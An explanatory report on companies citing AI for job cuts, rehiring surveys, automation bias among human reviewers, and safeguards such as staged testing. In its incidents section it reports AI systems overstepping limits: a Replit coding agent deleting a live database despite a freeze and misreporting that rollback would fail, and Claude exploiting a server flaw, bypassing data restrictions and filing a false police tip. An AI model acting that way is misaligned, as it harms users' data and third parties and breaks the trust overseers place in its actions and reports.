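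Investors pushed Block's shares up by more than 20% overnight, long before anyone could check the claim. That gain was unusual. In a Financial Times analysis reprinted by The Irish Times, fewer than half of AI-related job cut announcements raised the share price the next day, and companies that cited AI trailed the Nasdaq by almost 10% over the next 30 trading days.

Amazon changed its explanation more openly. Andy Jassy wrote a memo about AI in June 2025, then attributed the October cuts to culture and layers of management. Abdel-Fattah lists Amazon with Salesforce under "sustained substitution" because neither has publicly reversed its cuts. This reasoning is weak for Amazon, because a company that removes managers it never needed has no reason to rehire them, so the lack of a reversal fits Jassy's later explanation just as well as it fits AI. It is stronger evidence of substitution at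 Salesforce, where customers kept asking for help and people or software had to answer them.

Amazon's cuts could have been anticipatory, given the June memo. They could also have been partly meant to finance the company's heavy spending on AI data centres. They are harder to call pretextual, because the chief executive played down AI's role even though investors might have welcomed that explanation.

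### Qantas

On 10 November 2026 the airline Qantas said that a deal with the consulting firm Accenture would affect about 850 corporate jobs, roughly 3% of its Australian workforce. Xinhua's *Qantas says 850 jobs to be affected by outsourcing deal* (2026) reports that Accenture staff, mostly in India, will take over some corporate services and then change them "through automation and AI over time". Qantas had not yet decided what would happen to each affected employee, but said it would try to find them other roles.

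Qantas chief executive Vanessa Hudson attributed the job cuts to the "unprecedented" pace of AI, according to The New Daily's *Union slams 'chilling' Qantas decision to cut 850 jobs* (2026). The Australian Services Union accused the airline of using AI "to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". Uri Gal, a professor at the University of Sydney Business School, asked why Qantas first has to give the work to other people if AI is making these jobs redundant. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) reports that Qantas did not respond to the specific concerns about AI washing.

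One possible answer to Gal is that Accenture may be better than an airline at standardising and automating paperwork, and companies sometimes have to tidy up a messy process before they can automate it. That would explain why Qantas hired Accenture, but not why most of the work moved to India. Lower wages there are a simpler explanation. Qantas had reason to look for savings, since its annual profit had fallen by 19.7% and it was adjusting fares and flights to cope with higher fuel costs.

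Up to 850 Australians may lose their jobs at Qantas in 2027. AI looks like a largely pretextual explanation, although Qantas was open about the other cause, the move to India. Offshoring is not one of the four kinds of cut. The later automation is anticipatory.

Hudson also openly appealed to what other companies were doing. "Leading organisations around the world are well progressed" in using AI to change how they work, she said, and standing still was not an option, according to CNA's *Qantas to cut 850 jobs as it rushes to keep pace with AI* (2026). She gave no evidence there about Qantas's own paperwork, though she may have had some and left it out. The telecoms company Telstra had already moved work to India from its own AI venture with Accenture, so Qantas may also have followed the same consultant's advice, as American universities did when they restructured.

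### Does a reversal mean that AI failed?

Abdel-Fattah's paper treats a job as a bundle of tasks, some of them routine. She argues that a firm automates the routine tasks, sees that AI now handles most of the volume, and concludes that it can remove the whole job. But the few cases left over carry most of the risk. A bot that handles 94 of 100 enquiries well can still cause a bank serious losses if the other six come from fraud victims. When the firm discovers this, it keeps the AI but brings people back to handle exceptions and check the AI's work, which she calls recalibration.

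Her best evidence comes from Ford, which relied on AI to check quality against its written design requirements. Those requirements left out what experienced engineers had learned from decades of seeing parts fail. Quality declined, warranty claims rose, and Ford rehired 350 veteran engineers. It then reported lower warranty and recall costs, a measurable result, unlike a chief executive's change of mind. But the paper says many of the engineers left before anyone recorded what they knew, and it doesn't show that Ford had dismissed them because of AI.

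Other cases fit less well:

- IBM automated about 94% of routine personnel enquiries, then announced that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States. New recruits across a whole company are not the return of its personnel staff.
- Duolingo, the language-learning company, withdrew a rule that tied performance reviews to AI use. It had never laid off a full-time employee, and Abdel-Fattah rightly treats this as a response to public anger.
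- JPMorgan Chase moved people whom AI had displaced into other jobs, so it had no cut to reverse.
- Klarna appears in her table alongside Ford and Commonwealth Bank as a case of "complete reinstatement" of staff. This is wrong. Klarna hired a handful of freelancers while its own headcount kept falling.

The recalibration argument also confuses whether the AI was useful with whether the job cuts were sound. None of these firms abandoned its AI, which is good evidence that the tools were useful but doesn't show that the cuts were justified. If a bank dismisses 45 people, finds that it needs them and keeps the bot, then buying the bot was reasonable but cutting the jobs was a mistake. Calling that mistake "recalibration" understates it, especially for someone who lost a job in between.

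Abdel-Fattah writes that firms that have not reversed their cuts may be at an earlier stage, or their work may suit automation better, and the evidence doesn't yet show which. She also accepts that the limits of what AI can do will keep changing. They have probably changed already, because Commonwealth Bank and Klarna were using systems from 2025 or earlier, and firms can now buy much better ones. The two companies' troubles are therefore better evidence about hasty decisions than about the limits of AI at the end of 2026.

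One of her cases could test the theory. Nurses at Montefiore lost their jobs after the hospital adopted new software. They had argued appeals with insurers, which takes the kind of judgement that she expects AI to handle badly. Their union has filed a grievance, and by July the hospital had not rehired anyone.

### Surveys of regret and rehiring

Abdel-Fattah supports her case studies with several surveys. The companies behind them all sell services to employers who are cutting, planning or hiring staff.

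| Sponsor | What it sells | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgvue | Workforce-planning software | Business leaders in several countries | 39% had made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of those said it was a mistake |
| Robert Half | Recruitment | 2,000 US hiring managers | 32% of organisations that cut a role because of AI rehired for the same role |
| Careerminds | Support for dismissed workers | 600 heads of personnel | 32.7% had rehired for 25% to 50% of the roles they cut, and 35.6% for more than half |

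In the Orgvue survey, 55% of the leaders who had made AI layoffs regretted them, or about 21% of everyone who answered. News stories often shorten this to "55% of companies regret AI layoffs". The leaders' regret might be about how many people they dismissed, or which ones, rather than whether AI could do the work.

Abdel-Fattah writes that Forrester independently found the same 55% as Orgvue, and treats this as confirmation. But Forrester is at least as likely to have repeated Orgvue's number as to have matched it to the percentage point by chance in a separate survey. Until someone publishes two different questionnaires, it is safer to count the two figures as one survey.

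The two rehiring surveys gave very different results. In one, about a third of organisations that cut a role had rehired for it. In the other, more than two-thirds had rehired for at least a quarter of the roles they cut, although that should be a harder test to meet. Differences in the questions or respondents must explain much of the gap, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for employers in general.

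The surveys also don't compare rehiring after AI cuts with rehiring after other layoffs. Firms often refill posts after ordinary layoffs, when orders recover or a manager realises that the wrong person left. If 25% of roles cut for other reasons also come back, a figure of 32% for AI cuts is unremarkable, but if the usual share is 5%, it is a very bad result for the firms.

In the Robert Half survey, 40% of managers who rehired said AI could not replace what the departed employee knew about the organisation, 38% said it needed more supervision than they had expected, and 35% said the productivity gains were smaller than expected. Rehiring was most common in finance, at 44%, and less common in customer support, where the best-known reversals happened.

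Gartner predicts that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. This prediction often appears beside these surveys, but it is a forecast and covers only customer service. Abdel-Fattah's table wrongly applies it to all AI-attributed cuts.

An IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives bears more on why firms moved so early than on what happened later. Ivanova reports that 64% of them said the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. Only one AI project in four had delivered the promised return. The executives' admission is striking, even though IBM sells AI and advice about it and "some technologies" is a vague phrase.

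### Why well-known cases can't give a rate

The companies above can't be used to estimate how often AI layoffs go wrong, because they are famous for reasons connected with how their layoffs turned out.

Suppose 1,000 firms cut staff because of AI and 100 of them later reverse the cut, a true rate of 10%. Journalists find reversals interesting, so they report one in five of them, which makes 20 stories. They report only one in a hundred of the other 900 firms, which makes nine. In those 29 stories, 69% of the firms reversed their cuts.

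Abdel-Fattah infers that the public record may also understate the problem, because a smaller company can put up with worse service without outsiders noticing and has every reason to rehire quietly. Nobody can check this, since the evidence would be unreported cases.

We could conclude very little from a low number of reversals so far, because most of the AI-attributed cuts on record date from 2026 and a company can take more than a year to admit a problem. Siemiatkowski admitted to lower quality fifteen months after Klarna's announcement. If Block's cut went wrong at the same speed, the company would admit it in May 2027.

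Researchers could get a real rate by choosing the firms before they know the outcomes. They could take every employer that cited AI for job cuts in May 2026, when the monthly count was highest, and check headcount, job advertisements for the same roles, spending on contractors and customer complaints a year later. They would need a matching list of employers that cut staff that month for other reasons, to show how many of the rehirings would have happened anyway.

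## What goes wrong when AI is deployed in haste with little oversight?

Errors that someone would otherwise have caught get through. Every AI system makes some mistakes, and the harm depends largely on who checks the system's output and what the system can change without permission. In four well-documented incidents from 2025 and 2026, poor checking or a missing technical barrier let an error through. Nobody has shown that layoffs caused any of these incidents, although there are good reasons to expect layoffs to weaken oversight.

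### How imitation and early cuts weaken oversight

A firm that copies a rival's AI programme may also copy its timetable. Suppose an insurer hears that a competitor's software now settles most claims, and promises investors that its own will do the same by June. The deadline leaves no time to test the software on the insurer's own claims, some of which fall under old policies with unusual terms. Software that worked for the competitor may get these wrong.

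The clerks who know about the old policies may also leave before anyone discovers the problem. Written procedures seldom contain everything experienced staff know, as Ford learned before it rehired its veteran engineers.

Staff who remain after layoffs have more to check, because AI can produce work faster than people can read it. When 802 developers at one company doubled the number of code changes they proposed, their colleagues had twice as many to review. If a firm also dismisses reviewers, the rest have to skim or skip some of the work.

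Reviewers may also come to trust a system that is usually right and stop looking for its mistakes. Employees feel more negative about AI after layoffs attributed to it, which might make them more suspicious of its output or less interested in correcting it.

Adopting AI quickly can overwhelm a firm's reviewers even when the firm is growing and dismisses no one, and a firm that dismisses clerks may have no trouble if it keeps enough good reviewers.

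### What a smaller review team lets through

Suppose an AI assistant handles 10,000 cases a week and gets 2% of them wrong, which makes 200 errors. Reviewers check half the cases, chosen at random, and catch 80% of the errors in them. They therefore see 100 errors and correct 80, and the other 120 reach customers. If layoffs reduce checking to a tenth of cases, reviewers see 20 errors and correct 16, so 184 get through. In general:

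*errors that get through = cases × error rate × (1 − share checked × share caught)*

| Situation | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers check half the cases | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Reviewers check a tenth | 200 | 16 | 184 |
| Reviewers check half but catch only 20% of errors | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Cases double, and reviewers still check 5,000 | 400 | 80 | 320 |
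| Reviewers check a tenth, and the AI's error rate is 0.5% | 50 | 4 | 46 |

The number of errors caught is a misleading measure of quality because it falls when fewer cases are checked. If reviewers go from checking half the cases to checking a tenth, and the errors they catch fall from 80 a week to 16, a manager who watches only that number would see an 80% improvement, even though 53% more errors reach customers. Dividing the errors caught by the number of cases checked avoids this mistake, because the result is 1.6% both times.

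Whether cutting reviewers saves money depends on what an error costs. If each reviewer checks 500 cases and costs $1,500 a week, going from ten reviewers to two saves $12,000 a week and lets 64 more errors through. The firm saves money overall only if the average error costs less than $187.50. A misspelt name costs almost nothing, but a wrongly refused insurance claim can cost thousands.

Better AI can make up for less checking. At an error rate of 1.3%, checking a tenth of cases lets through about as many errors as checking half of them at 2%. AI systems improved so much during 2026 that some firms with fewer reviewers probably make fewer mistakes than before. But a firm can't know that it is one of them unless somebody has measured the error rate.

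Experienced reviewers can choose which cases to check. If they can pick out the tenth of cases that contains half the errors, they will catch as many errors as they would by checking half the cases at random. Losing these reviewers may therefore do more damage than the loss of their hours alone.

### Why reviewers miss the errors of a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. A reviewer might approve a wrong answer despite evidence against it, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

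*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the clearest measurement, an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

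In the example above, reviewers who catch 20% of errors instead of 80% let 180 errors through even though they check half the cases. That is nearly as bad as cutting the review team by four fifths. But a firm can't infer from the experiment what its own reviewers would do. The researchers made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, far more than a hospital would accept from a real product, and the readers weren't treating patients.

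Other studies found smaller effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. Both groups abandoned their own answer for a wrong AI suggestion less than 10% of the time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by a large group of experts, cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions if corrections took extra work or if they already thought well of AI. A firm that gives reviewers a one-click "approve" button and a long form for rejections is therefore likely to get too many approvals.

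Automation bias is weaker among professionals doing their normal work. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine of the studies reviewed found automation bias and four did not. The four that found none all had experts do tasks from their own field, while many of the other nine used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answers. This is good news for a firm whose reviewers have time and care about the result, but after a large layoff, a reviewer with a quota of 200 cases a day may behave more like the online workers.

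*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, also found little sign of copying. Researchers randomly assigned some consultations to include a chatbot's assessment of the patient. A classifier did little better than guessing when it tried to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's text, but weaker evidence that they would have caught a serious mistake, because the test did not single out the consultations in which the chatbot was wrong.

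Explanations from an AI system do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

A firm's claims about a system's accuracy can matter as much as the accuracy itself. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which 30% of AI-drafted client briefs contained a wrong figure. When the researchers told reviewers the true error rate, all 40 reviews included at least one check against the source data. When they gave the rate as 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no such check, and wrong figures reached the client in nine briefs. Reviewers corrected the error whenever they looked up the relevant line, so they missed errors because they did not check.

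The reviewers seem to have been AI models, so the size of the effect may differ for human reviewers. But people who think errors are rare also have less reason to look for them. An executive who exaggerates an AI system's accuracy to impress investors may therefore also weaken the firm's own checks, if its reviewers believe the claim.

### Four incidents and their causes

The table shows what is known about four incidents, and whether anyone has shown that haste, thin oversight or staff cuts contributed.

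| Incident | Known cost | Haste | Thin oversight | Staff cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's report for the Australian government, 2025 | Refund of more than A$97,000 | Not shown | Admitted | Not shown |
| Replit's coding agent, 2025 | A deleted database, later recovered | Not shown | Shown | Not shown |
| Amazon's retail outages, 2026 | Nearly six hours without checkout in one outage | Some evidence | Some evidence | Alleged and denied |
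| Claude's false police tip, 2026 | Little, because a filter marked it as spam | Not shown | Shown | Not shown |

Australia's workplace relations department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The report cited academic papers that do not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment (Paoli, 2025). In a September letter to the finance department, Deloitte (2025) explained that its team had used AI tools just before publication to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Deloitte investigated after a newspaper asked about the sources, seven weeks after the date on the report.

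That October, Deloitte (2025) admitted in an apology to the department that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". This is hard to reconcile with its September letter, in which it said that staff had reviewed the output in line with their training and company policy. Either the rules were too weak or people didn't follow them, and both count as thin oversight. Deloitte did not blame a deadline or a shortage of staff in either letter. The refund was about 22% of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department said the substance of the review stood.

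In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing an AI coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. It also wrongly reported that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin then recovered the data by hand, according to Fortune (2025).

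The freeze evidently did not stop the agent from changing live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was automatically separating test databases from live ones. He also promised better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. NDTV reports that he offered Lemkin a refund. The fixes are good evidence that the accident happened because there was no adequate barrier between the agent and live data. Replit may have released the tool too early, but no one has shown that it left out the barrier to save time, and layoffs played no known part.

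Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, including a nearly six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The briefing note also listed AI uses whose safeguards were "not yet fully established", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

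Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Amazon also denied introducing new approval rules for AI-assisted changes, which the press had reported based on the briefing note. It blamed the long outage on a faulty software deployment, but it is unclear whether this was the incident that involved the AI tool.

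Even in Amazon's version, oversight was weak, since the engineer trusted the advice and no safeguard contained the result. The briefing note is some evidence of haste, because it suggests that engineers were using AI in new ways before the company had worked out how to do so safely.

The evidence about layoffs is much thinner. According to *Amazon Faces Outages After AI‑Driven Code Changes* (2026), engineers pointed out that the rise in incidents coincided with the 16,000 layoffs in January, but Amazon denied a link. The page deserves little weight because it is a short summary of press reports and seems to get a senior executive's name wrong. A colleague who knew the wiki was out of date might have prevented the mistake, but no one has shown that such a person was laid off. Amazon could test for a link by comparing incidents per software change in teams that lost people and teams that did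 not.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a similar dispute over an earlier disruption. An employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent fix a problem "without intervention", The Stack reports. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, said that only one service was affected, and made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* reports that the company also said it has no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but provided no data.

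In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic described four kinds of unintended action by its model Claude during testing and internal use, including running commands on a server through a software flaw and getting around restrictions on data. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

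In one case, a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, and they found that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

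The delay is strong evidence of little oversight, because a person checking the forms the model submitted could have caught the tip within a day. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, reports that Anthropic thinks clearer task instructions about what the model was allowed to do might have prevented some failures, and that it has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. There is no evidence of staff cuts or of copying a competitor. The case matters to ordinary firms because a company that builds AI, and knows it better than its customers do, still took weeks to report what its model had done.

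Like the well-known layoff reversals, these incidents can't show how often AI deployments fail.

### Safeguards that have evidence behind them

A firm can test an AI system in stages. It can run the system beside its staff on its own cases, then let it handle a small share alone, and expand only if the results hold up. If the assistant in the example starts with 500 cases a week, it makes about ten errors instead of 200, and reviewers can check every case. The clinic trial shows that firms can also assign the system at random. Commonwealth Bank might have kept its 45 staff from the start if it had tested its voice bot this way.

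*Counting the Bandages* gives a simple rule for when a firm can drop review. The firm chooses the highest error rate it could accept without review, *q*, and then needs about 3/*q* consecutive error-free checks on the same kind of task. If the true rate were *q*, the chance of that many clean checks would be (1 − *q*) to the power 3/*q*, or about 5%. A firm that can accept 1% needs 300 clean checks, and one that can accept 0.1% needs 3,000.

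The AI model made no errors of its own in 140 of the briefs it drafted, so an error rate above about 2% is unlikely. The paper concludes that the firm could have skipped review at those stakes, but only because someone had counted the model's errors.

The rule assumes that reviewers notice every error. A firm can estimate how many they notice by planting known errors among the cases. The paper cautions that this can overstate how many real errors reviewers catch, because planted ones may be easier to spot. A firm whose reviewers find 80% of planted errors should assume that they find a smaller share of the real ones.

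**Better tools for reviewers.** Good tools can speed up oversight. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people checking whether creditors had met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the person sued does not respond. The assistant pointed reviewers to passages in the documents. With it, they made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and finished most of the checks 24% to 34% faster. A tool that shows reviewers where to look directly addresses the failure in *Counting the Bandages*.

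Making a named person responsible for an AI system's output may reduce errors, but the evidence is indirect. According to the International AI Safety Report, automation bias seems to vary with accountability, and there is weaker evidence of it among professionals with a stake in their work. Naming someone probably helps only if that person has time to check the output and the authority to stop the system. Deloitte's staff had training and written policies, but the firm still released work containing errors.

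Lemkin was able to restore his data, and Replit's separation of test and live databases should limit the harm from a similar mistake. A firm that hands customer service to AI also needs a fallback, such as a phone line with enough trained people to take over if the system fails, and should test it in advance. Lost staff are much harder to recover than lost data, and some firms that cut jobs too early had to recruit again.

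There is a fairly strong case for keeping experienced staff until the system has proved itself. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-imaging decisions, the odds that a more senior trainee would show automation bias were about 91% lower than a junior's. If juniors followed half of the wrong estimates, seniors would follow about 8%. The study had only 20 trainees, so the true difference may be much smaller. Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment lost almost half their accuracy, so experience alone is not enough. Reviewers could also write down their own answer before they see the AI's, so that they have to look at the case first.

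In the example, keeping eight extra reviewers for six months would cost $312,000. If they confirmed that the error rate was 2%, laying them off would save money only where the average error costs less than $187.50. If they found a rate of 0.5%, the threshold would rise to $750, and the same layoffs would make sense for many more kinds of work.
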